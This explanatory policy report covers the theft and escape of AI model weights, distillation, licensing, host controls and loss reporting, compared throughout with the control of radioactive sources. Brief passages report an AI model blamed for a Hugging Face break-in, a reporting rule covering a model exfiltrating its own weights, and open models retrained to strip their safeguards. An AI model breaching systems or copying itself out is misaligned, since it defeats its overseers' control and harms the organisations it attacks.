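RAND's framework for protecting weights has five security levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third. A company at the third level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had written in August that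 its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

OpenAI and Anthropic could protect their models better, but doing so would slow their work. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, recommends cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting what employees can access. Employees need some of that access to do their research. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology, though information about a model is much less useful to a thief than the model itself.

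### Incidents in 2026 that were not escapes of weights

News reports in 2026 used the words "leak", "breach" and "escape" for quite different events. In the most serious, a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic said in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. A member of the group had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

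One member of the group had legitimate access to Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them, and a breach at Mercor, a company that produces training data for AI, had exposed information about Anthropic's other models. The group used this to guess where Mythos was online. The article *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* attributes the access to inside knowledge and a lucky guess, and says the group did not steal the model wholesale. The group only sent requests to a model that stayed on somebody else's computers, and a company can cut off such access once it finds out.

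Reports of an earlier "Mythos leak", in March, concerned only a draft blog post about a future model. iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* traces the leak to a fault in the system that manages Anthropic's website.

A packaging error that month also made public the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets its models write and edit software on a user's computer. The code ran to about 2,000 files and 500,000 lines by CPO Magazine's count, and people quickly copied it. According to Security Point Break's *Anthropic Scrambles to Contain Major Leak of ‘Claude Code’ Secrets* (2026), Anthropic said the mistake exposed neither customer data nor model weights. Someone with this code can see how Anthropic gives its models instructions and tools, but still needs a model to run with it. Anthropic first used a copyright request to remove thousands of copies and adaptations from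 GitHub, then narrowed the request to 96 repositories.

In May a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories from Mistral and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. The repositories contained source code and training data, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. In July OpenAI attributed a break-in at Hugging Face to one of its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so that incident concerned the behaviour of a running system.

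### Copying what a model can do

A competitor can also acquire some of a model's abilities without ever having its weights. The technique is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The competitor sends the first model, known as the teacher, a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers to the same questions. If x₁ to xₙ are the questions and y₁ to yₙ the teacher's answers, training adjusts the student's weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

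L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x₁, θ) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)]

Here p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the student gives answer y to question x. The sum shrinks as the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, and it has its own weights. It usually learns the topics covered by the questions best, so whoever runs the process has to choose the questions well. They also have to pay for the training.

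Developers routinely distill their own models to make small ones that are cheap to run, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, a March 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used large networks of accounts to extract abilities from Claude, in breach of its terms. Spreading the questions over many accounts makes it harder for the developer to notice that they are connected. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 included distillation among seven areas of harm, and the company said it had disrupted the operations it described, according to CyberScoop.

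Distillation does not copy the original model's weights, although some reports call it theft. The developer therefore has no missing item to report and no copy to recover. Its best chance of stopping the process is while the questions are still arriving at its servers, when it can look for suspicious accounts and close them. A register of who holds the original weights could be complete and accurate without including the student model.

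## Four answers to whether escaped weights can be controlled

People who write about escaped weights generally accept that nobody can recall a file once strangers have saved it, but they disagree about what governments should do next. One response is to license and punish holders anyway, much as governments do with radioactive sources. Others are to prevent escapes, to regulate the companies that run models and supply computing power, and to prepare for misuse by strengthening whatever an attacker would target. Many writers support more than one of these.

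### License holders and punish unlicensed possession

One answer is that the state should license the holders of dangerous models, record who has each copy, require holders to report losses, prosecute people who hold copies without a licence, and delete the copies it finds. Governments have tried parts of this programme, but it is hard to find anyone who publicly defends prosecuting private holders, so the following argument is one that such a person could make. A law can reduce harm without catching everyone who breaks it. Governments still license radioactive sources even though hospitals and factories lose some of them. Anyone who wants to run a model on their own machine needs a copy of the weights. If holding one without permission is a crime, some people will not download it, and companies with something to lose will delete theirs.

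Suppose 10,000 people want a copy of an escaped model and 100 of them intend serious harm. A new law deters 80 per cent of the harmless users and 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. That leaves 70 dangerous holders, so if all 100 were equally capable, expected harm falls by 30 per cent. The law also stops 7,920 harmless people from using the model. It could be worthwhile if a single misuse might kill thousands, but may not be if the worst likely result is more spam. The benefit lasts only while the remaining holders keep the file to themselves, since any of them could supply the 30 dangerous users the law deterred.

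The United States briefly had a licensing rule for weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export certain weights to any country or to pass them on once abroad. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS chose computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability. The proxy works rather like activity in the IAEA's ranking of radioactive sources, but it is less reliable because a competitor can distil a strong model into one that takes far less computation to train.

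The rule exempted open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that BIS began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025 and told its officials not to enforce it. The essay also argues that today's open-weight models exceed the capabilities the rule was meant to restrict. If so, a government that revived the rule would have to either restrict closed models more tightly than equally capable open ones or license files that are already on private computers around the world.

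The Commerce Department tried again on the evening of 12 June 2026, this time with an order to one company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were now under export controls. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Anthropic had to bar all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The government later removed the controls. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed* calls the order the first to treat a frontier model itself, rather than the chips it runs on,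 as a controlled item.

R Street, an American think tank, considers the whole approach mistaken. It argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce them by checking inventories of items with serial numbers. The June order also had little to do with possession. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of such models normally stay on American servers, and foreign customers use the models without holding the weights. Anthropic could comply overnight because it, rather than its customers, had the weights.

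A law on possession would also raise constitutional questions in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way. Other countries might not pass a similar law. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says it is open to interpretation whether existing multilateral export-control standards apply to AI models. If one country licensed holders and its neighbours did not, people could download the weights from abroad.

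Possession control looks most plausible for the few organisations that hold weights with the developer's permission. Miqu was leaked by an employee of one of Mistral's customers. A licence could have required that customer to limit who could copy the file and to report its loss, and a regulator could have fined the customer afterwards. Neither the licence nor the fine would have affected the people who downloaded Miqu from Hugging Face.

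### Guard the weights before they escape

If nobody can recover a file after it spreads, control has to come before the first unauthorised copy. RAND built its 2024 study on this idea. It interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It then defined the five security levels by which attackers a company at each level could probably stop.

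| Security level | Attackers a company could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-backed hacking groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations |
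| 5 | The most capable institutions in the world, in their highest-priority operations |

Companies add measures at each level and keep the earlier ones. At level 2, a company stores weights only on servers and monitors the copies on its network, which amounts to an internal register. At level 3, employees use the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and the company tightly restricts who can use it. At level 4, the company isolates the storage and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave it.

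The speed limit works because the file is so large. Slowing the connection from 100 megabits per second to 1 would lengthen the theft of a terabyte from 22 hours to 93 days, giving the company much longer to notice. The slower connection could still carry about 20,000 words of text a second, so the limit need not stop the model from answering questions. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need about 23 days.

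RAND also recommends cutting the number of people with access. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, explained why in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). He imagined a chief executive who gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent confident in each of them. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does so is

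1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

With five employees the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Nevo chose the 98 per cent figure as an illustration, and a company would struggle to measure the real one. But employees can be bribed or extorted, and the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

A company can also lose its weights through its suppliers. Nevo's example is an attack that began in 2019, when hackers hid a backdoor in software updates from a company called SolarWinds. Some 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates. The hackers, whom analysts have linked to Russian intelligence, then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and several US government departments. They had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. An AI company that lost its weights this way could believe for a year that it still had the only copy.

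Newer models reduce the value of a stolen one, but Nevo doubts that this makes theft much less worrying. He accepts that the loss of value matters for economic competition between countries. His main concern is that someone will use a stolen model to do something terrible, and a better model elsewhere does not prevent that.

The same reasoning applies to deliberate publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two releases. The developer of one model could reverse its release after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the other, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The paper adds that people have retrained thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards.

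*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting models into three tiers. Developers would keep the most capable models closed but could still publish weights in the lower two tiers, which would preserve benefits such as private use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent auditing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* asks only that the government include open-weight models when it reviews AI risks. The article accepts that such models promote competition, and attributes their exclusion from the review partly to a campaign led by the chip maker Nvidia and a new trade group. RAND likewise thinks the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access.

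Guarding weights does nothing about models that have already escaped. For new models, its value depends partly on how soon somebody else publishes an equally capable one. In June 2026 nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the US government that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. On that estimate, preventing a theft today delays public access to similar abilities by months, which is still worthwhile if people use the time to prepare.

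### Control the companies that host and run models

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where a few companies handle something that many users need.

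Computing power is an obvious thing to control because chips, unlike weights, can't be copied with a disk. A person who wants to retrain a large model or run it for thousands of users needs many chips, and often rents them from a company that bills its customers and has to obey the law. Regulators can set rules for that company without knowing who has the weights. They could require it to identify its customers, look for signs of abuse and refuse to run certain models.

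*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an academic paper with almost the same title as the LessWrong essay, compares weights to encryption rather than to uranium centrifuges. Inspectors can count centrifuges, which are physical machines, but encryption software is information that people can copy and send anywhere. The paper therefore recommends moving control to hardware, which inspectors can verify. It argues that closing access to open-weight models would, on its own, push the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern.

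Cloud companies already collect some of the necessary information. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that these companies measure how much computing power each customer uses so that they can bill for it. They recommend adding know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who its customers are, as banks do. A provider could then cut off a customer who turned out to be dangerous, whereas a manufacturer cannot easily switch off a chip it has sold. But while billing records can show that someone has used thousands of chips for a month, they can't show that someone has rented one machine for an afternoon to run an escaped model.

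The US Department of Commerce drafted a rule along these lines. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, make foreign resellers do the same, and report the training of large AI models. It never took effect. Its identity checks would have covered only foreigners, so an American could have rented a machine for an escaped model without being checked.

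For weights that are already public, Tse and colleagues expect customer checks and monitoring to shift to the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them, which they call the main remaining levers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes making commercial distributors legally responsible for foreseeable harms, in proportion to their role, and points to the European Union's revised product liability rules, which already cover software. A distributor that risked paying damages would have a reason to check what it hosts. A rule for commercial distributors would not cover a hobbyist who shares a torrent for free.

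Regulators could also look at what models produce. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that officials have focused on chips and weights and largely neglected outputs. A host can monitor the outputs of a model it runs for customers, but someone with a private copy can generate the same text without anyone else seeing it.

The June order to Anthropic gives some idea of what a host can do. The company disabled two models worldwide within hours of receiving a letter. No government could do that with a published file. But Anthropic also cut off American customers whom the order did not cover, because it could not tell them apart from foreigners quickly enough. Better identity checks might have avoided this, but they would have required every customer to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

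Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against relying on any one chokepoint. Developers have found ways to do more with fewer chips, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies policing it. The paper recommends several layers of control, including limits on computing power for training and on access to inference (running a finished model). Even several layers would miss a person who runs a compressed model on their own graphics card. People who favour controlling hosts must therefore believe that the worst kinds of misuse need more computing power than one such card provides, or services that only a company can provide.

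### Expect copies to spread and strengthen defences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and co-authors, 2024) argues that restricting a capability becomes harder as more developers learn to produce it, and that restrictions also block harmless uses. It therefore recommends adaptation, which means reducing the damage that a capability does once people have it. Society can try to prevent harmful uses, defend itself against those that occur and repair the damage afterwards. Against email fraud, for example, police can prosecute the fraudsters, companies can require a second person to approve large payments, and banks can compensate the victims. None of these measures depends on which model wrote the email or where the fraudster got the model.

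In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more directly against keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They consider such policies hard to enforce and worry that society would come to depend on a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning many overlapping protections that keep working when one fails. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links as well as the text.

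Defenders also use the models that governments want to restrict. The security experts who protested against the June order wrote that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws in software but not uniquely good, and that professionals use several other models for security audits every day. They feared that the government was taking the best tools away from the people who fix flaws, while attackers could use open-weight models. This argument is strongest when defenders can act first. To do so, the software's maker has to fix the flaw and users have to install the update before an attacker exploits it, and many organisations are slow to update.

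Supporters of open weights see wide possession as a benefit. In July 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, Nvidia organised an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft (2026) also published. Its signatories argue that when many organisations can adapt and run advanced models, competition increases among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, which lowers costs. A business with its own copy controls its data and cannot become locked into a single supplier. The signatories also argue that America will lead in AI by getting it into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that a model on a local machine keeps working when the cloud or the connection to it fails.

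The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88 per cent of the AI that large American businesses use through APIs. Its author works for the AI company Reflection and sees open weights as a remedy for this concentration. The US agency NTIA had earlier said that open-weight models have a wide range of benefits, but that advanced models also bring greater risks.

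Some of these advocates have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and would presumably sell a lot of them if thousands of companies ran their own models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and did not sign the letter. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google also left their names off at first but signed within days. *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposes a blanket ban, but Masnick complains that the company would still ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

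Even when many people have a model's weights, they may still depend on its supplier. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is giving weights away to sell the products and services around them, which customers then depend on. Such a customer could keep its copy of the model and still find it expensive to leave its supplier.

Others argue that restrictions are futile or even counterproductive. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, writes that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. A Lawfare article suggests that American limits on chip exports may have sped up the loss of the lead they were supposed to protect. Its evidence includes figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and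 about 61 per cent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's users may not be typical, and Chinese models could have become popular without the export limits.

Adaptation is difficult because some defences take much longer to build than a model takes to download. An email filter can improve within days, but replacing old software in hospitals or power stations takes years, and people with escaped weights will not wait. Adaptation also gives a government little to do today about a particular dangerous model, beyond warning the people it threatens.

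### Which answers fit together

Guarding and adaptation complement each other, because a company that delays an escape by six months gives software makers and public authorities six more months to prepare. Nevo has worked on both. He led RAND's study of weight security and co-wrote a paper on how to follow up suspicious orders for synthetic DNA, a check that could stop a would-be attacker no matter which model had advised them.

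Controls on hosts can support either strategy. Tse and colleagues recommend considering staged release, in which a developer gradually opens access and monitors use at each step before deciding whether to publish the weights. If it does, distribution platforms and cloud companies take over some of the monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models.

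The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* recommends that Europe build up defences against powerful models it does not control and use public contracts to support European developers of open-weight models. The think tank considers neither policy sufficient alone. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* makes a case for defensive AI and also pays attention to hosts, arguing that the debate over chips has distracted people from cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools.

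Publication causes more conflict. People who want to guard the most capable weights would forbid some releases that supporters of open weights consider valuable. The MAIAM tiers are one compromise, but someone must still make the hardest decision, which is where to draw the line below the top tier. If publicly available models are only months behind the frontier, that person would have to revise the line constantly, or models would cross it.

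Criminal penalties for possession are the hardest to combine with the other approaches. Security researchers need a copy of an escaped model to test defences against it, and companies need one to learn how to recognise it. A law could exempt both through licences. But hobbyists who had lawfully downloaded the model before its developer regretted publishing it would become offenders unless they deleted it, and they would have good reason not to tell anyone they had it. Licences for organisations that receive weights directly from a developer cause fewer problems and could extend RAND's security levels to customers and contractors.

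Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much privacy or competition to give up for safety. Others come down to five questions of fact:

1. Do developers and governments know which weights have escaped and who was supposed to have them?
2. Can anyone recognise an escaped copy after someone has compressed it, retrained it or merged it with another model?
3. Can hosts, cloud companies and chip suppliers stop enough copies from reaching or serving people who would misuse them?
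4. Can the authorities find the copies on private machines and get their holders to give up every one?
5. Does an escaped model become less dangerous with time, or can its developer make it so before it escapes?

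## Does anyone know what is missing? Registers and reports of loss

Nobody had reported the Juárez cobalt missing when it turned up in steel, and the clinic in Goiânia never told the regulator that it had moved. Governments have since built registers so that somebody notices when a source disappears. The American register is especially well documented, partly because government investigators have repeatedly tested the controls around it.

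### The international minimum and the European rules

The IAEA's Code of Conduct calls for states to keep a national register of the most dangerous radioactive sources and to protect the information in it, since a list of the sources and their addresses would be useful to a thief. The Code also says that a state should promptly tell its neighbours if it loses control of a source and the loss could affect them. There is no worldwide register of these sources.

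The European Union made similar rules binding on its members in a directive of December 2003 and moved them into a broader radiation-safety directive in 2013. Anyone who holds a high-activity source must record where it is and give the national authority a copy of the record. They must also check regularly that the source is still there and promptly report a loss or theft. The manufacturer puts a unique number on the source where practicable, and photographs of the source and its container accompany it, which helps anyone who finds it years later to identify it.

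Under the European rules, before a holder gets permission to use a high-activity source, it must also arrange for the source to be managed safely after use, through a financial guarantee or something equivalent. The arrangement must work even if the holder becomes insolvent.

The EU's definition of "high-activity" covers Categories 1 to 3, whereas the American national register covers only Categories 1 and 2. A caesium source of 0.5 TBq is therefore recorded in France but not in the American national register.

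### One source in the American system

The United States created its system more from fear of terrorism than of accidents. In 2002 the NRC and the Department of Energy set up a working group on "dirty bombs", conventional explosives that scatter radioactive material. The group recommended a web-based register the following year, and Congress required one in 2005, according to the NRC. About 1,300 licensees began reporting to the National Source Tracking System in January 2009. Before then, regulators had records of who held licences and how much material each licence allowed, but no single record of the actual sources or their movements, according to the NRC's 2026 request to renew the system's reporting form.

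Suppose a manufacturer makes a 3.7 TBq iridium-192 source for a weld-inspection camera. Category 2 begins at 0.8 TBq for iridium-192, so the source belongs in the register. The rule in the Federal Register (2006) requires the manufacturer to give the source a unique serial number. The manufacturer then reports the source's model, serial number, isotope, activity and date of manufacture.

Before shipping the source to an inspection company, the manufacturer has to confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an online verification system. It then files a second report with the buyer's licence number and address, the shipping date and the expected arrival date. The buyer reports the source's arrival. eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, the current text of the rule, gives both companies until the close of the next business day to file. The register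 doesn't track shipments in real time, but if the source leaves the factory and never arrives, it should show a transfer without a receipt.

Each January the inspection company compares its sources with those the register lists under its name. It must resolve any differences and confirm by 31 January that the data are correct. If it discovers an error at another time of year, it has five business days to fix it.

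After three or four months the company sends the weakened source back, which produces another pair of reports. Whoever finally disposes of it reports the date, the method and the number of the waste container. The register can also drop a source because it has decayed, as the NRC's *National Source Tracking System* (2010) explains. For this one, the time until it falls below Category 2 is

t = 74 days × log₂(3.7 / 0.8) ≈ 163 days

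The system is cheap by government standards, costing about $3.4 million a year to run by the NRC's estimate. In 2026, about 977 licensees were sending it about 17,825 submissions a year, according to the NRC's *Information Collection* (2026). Most licensees report online, though the NRC still receives about 37 faxes a year. Licensees have never used any of the 97 optional fields that the NRC added for their convenience when it built the system.

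The NRC acknowledges that the register can't stop a theft. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes a technician in Arizona who stole three iridium-192 devices from his workplace in April 2019, intending to release the material at a nearby shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. A licensee who discovers an actual or attempted theft of Category 1 or 2 material must call the local police immediately and notify the NRC within four hours, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

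### Buying sources with forged licences

GAO has also tried to buy radioactive material under false pretences. In 2007 it set up a shell company, obtained a genuine NRC licence, and altered it. Suppliers then agreed to sell the company a dangerous quantity. In 2016 GAO created three shell companies and got one of them a genuine licence to hold a single Category 3 source. It used the original licence to order one source and an altered copy to order another from a different supplier.

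For the third test, GAO set up five shell companies with websites and forged their licences from images it found on the internet, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two American suppliers accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped Category 3 sources. A GAO investigator posing as a company representative inspected and refused each delivery, and the shipper took it back, so the sources never left the control of the suppliers or the shipper.

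The forgeries worked because suppliers of Category 3 material can satisfy the rules by obtaining a copy of the buyer's licence, without checking it with anyone. Even a supplier who tried to check online would often have failed, because 30 of the 39 states that then ran their own licensing did not enter their Category 3 licences in the shared database.

One foreign supplier, which was about to sell GAO a source, did check the licence with a state regulator. The regulator recognised it as a fake and called the FBI, which contacted GAO. No American rule required the supplier to check, and it lost a sale by doing so. The NRC is probably describing the same order when it says that GAO failed to obtain a third source because someone identified the licence as fraudulent.

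GAO did not try to buy Category 1 or 2 material, because suppliers of those sources must verify the licence. That is some evidence that verification deters fraud, but the investigators did not test it. They did show that a buyer could avoid the stricter checks by placing smaller orders.

### How small sources add up

Category 2 begins at ten times the D-value, which makes it easy to rank a collection. Someone with several sources can divide the activity of each by the D-value for its isotope and add up the results:

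A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + … ≥ 10

If the total reaches ten, the collection is a Category 2 quantity. Two caesium-137 sources of 0.5 TBq each are enough, as are ten of 0.1 TBq each. None of these sources would appear in the tracking system, because it assesses each source separately and each is too small to be listed.

Lawful businesses accumulate sources too. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) describes companies that survey oil wells and keep several Category 3 sources of americium-241 in one storage area, where together they amount to a Category 1 or 2 quantity. The NRC counts sources as "aggregated" only if a person could reach a Category 2 total by breaching a single physical barrier. These companies kept theirs in separately locked containers, so the stricter security rules, including background checks on staff, did not apply, even though a thief who got into the room could have taken all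 the sources by breaking several locks.

GAO and the NRC disagree about how much this matters because they count different harms. The NRC bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation, which even a large dirty bomb might not cause. GAO wants the NRC to count evacuation, clean-up and lost business too. In 2019 a contractor accidentally breached a caesium source at a University of Washington medical building in Seattle. About 1.25 curies escaped, less than a Category 3 quantity. The building stayed closed until 2021, and the accident cost an estimated $156 million.

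GAO calculates from the NRC's figures that adding Category 3 sources and licences to the national systems would cost about $27 million over ten years. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, has estimated that one dirty bomb could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage. Tracking would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an attack over the decade by about one in 900, but nobody knows whether it would. NRC staff concluded in 2017 that the risk did not justify the expense, but GAO points out that their analysis quantified the costs and not the benefits.

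### A tied vote and a plan for fewer checks

The NRC responded to the 2022 purchases by reminding suppliers of the existing rules and promising new ones. Its officials told GAO that they could immediately order suppliers to telephone a regulator before every Category 3 sale, but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. They preferred to change the regulations through the ordinary process, which they expected to take until at least the end of 2023.

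In December 2022, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, that would have required suppliers of Category 3 material to verify each buyer's licence online or with the authority that issued it. In an emergency, a supplier could have accepted the buyer's word and checked by the end of the next business day. Applicants for new licences would have had to show that they intended to use the material as they claimed, for example by installing safety equipment first.

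In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two, with the fifth seat vacant, so the draft failed. In 2009, another two-to-two vote had blocked a plan to put Category 3 sources in the tracking system. By June 2024 the NRC had no further plans for either measure, eight years after GAO first recommended them.

The NRC has since moved towards fewer checks, under a May 2025 executive order requiring it to revise its regulations wholesale. Companies and hospitals with Category 2 material must currently verify every week that it is still there. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), a proposal published in April, would end this requirement. The weekly check was meant to limit how long a theft by an employee could go unnoticed. The NRC now argues that people who use a source every day will notice if it disappears, and that licensees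 must already monitor for unauthorised access and respond to it. It estimates that some 700 licensees would save $32.1 million over ten years, assuming that each check takes a manager an hour.

This argument is convincing for a weld-inspection camera in daily use but much weaker for a machine in storage, like the one that sat in a Juárez warehouse for six years. The April proposal would also drop the separate requirement to maintain and test the alarms meant to detect a theft. The NRC reasons that faults would be noticed in normal operation, but a broken alarm in a rarely used storeroom might not be.

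A second proposal, which the NRC (2026) published in May, would let users of portable gauges and some other lower-risk devices register with the agency instead of applying for individual licences. They could not accumulate enough material to trigger the stricter security rules. The NRC also wants to relax a two-year limit on how long some holders can keep a device they no longer use, because it says the limit constrains business. Holders sometimes need longer to arrange disposal, but many sources become orphans through long storage.

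Neither change is final. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, gives an expected date of 31 March 2027 for both.

### What a register of weights could record

A developer could give a model's weights something like a serial number by calculating a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program derives from a file. Changing a single byte produces a different hash. The register could list the hash alongside the model's name, the machines that store it, the people with access and any customers who have a copy. However, every exact copy has the same hash, so the hash identifies the model but not the copy. To tell copies apart, the developer would have to mark each one differently before handing it over.

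Stocktaking is a bigger problem. When a hospital checks its sources, it does a simple subtraction:

missing = items on the register − items found

If a thief has taken a hospital's only radioactive source, an inventory check will find one source on the register and none in storage. The same check, even repeated every day, would not reveal that a thief had copied a developer's only file of weights, because the original would still be where the developer left it.

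A developer can still use an inventory to find surplus copies. A researcher may have put the weights on a test machine and forgotten about them, or a contractor may have kept a copy after a project ended. Deleting these copies leaves a thief fewer places to steal from. But the inventory covers only machines that the developer can search, and a thief would keep the stolen copy somewhere else.

To notice a theft, a company has to record who opened the file, where the data went and how much left the network, as well as which copies it holds. Thefts can still be hard to spot, because authorised machines routinely read the whole weights file to run the model. A thief using an employee's account might leave a log entry that looks like ordinary work. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for over a year, although many of their victims had professional security teams.

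The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, contains a modest version of such a register. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to keep a secure internal registry of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. This registry is close to the second of the five steps in the control of radioactive sources, except that the company keeps the record itself. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

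Weak caesium sources that each fall below a threshold can add up to a stronger one. Nobody can assemble a frontier model from small models in this way, though running more copies of a small model gets more work done at once. The problem with thresholds for weights is that distillation and further research can give small models the abilities that the threshold was meant to catch.

### When a developer must report a loss

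Governments have begun to require or request reports when weights are stolen. Their rules differ considerably in what triggers a report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
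| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | "Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights", if it provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | A "serious cybersecurity breach", including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |

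Exfiltration means moving data out of a system without permission. The EU's "self-" covers a model that copies its own weights out.

California's condition of death or injury leaves a large gap. Under this condition, a developer that discovers a criminal group has copied its best model does not have to tell the state until someone has been hurt as a result. Even then, somebody would have to work out that the attacker used that model. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. This may prevent some thefts, but the state would not learn about a particular theft from what developers publish.

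New York's original wording would have covered many thefts before they caused harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely adopts California's definitions, so it would probably not cover a theft that had injured nobody. It keeps New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's.

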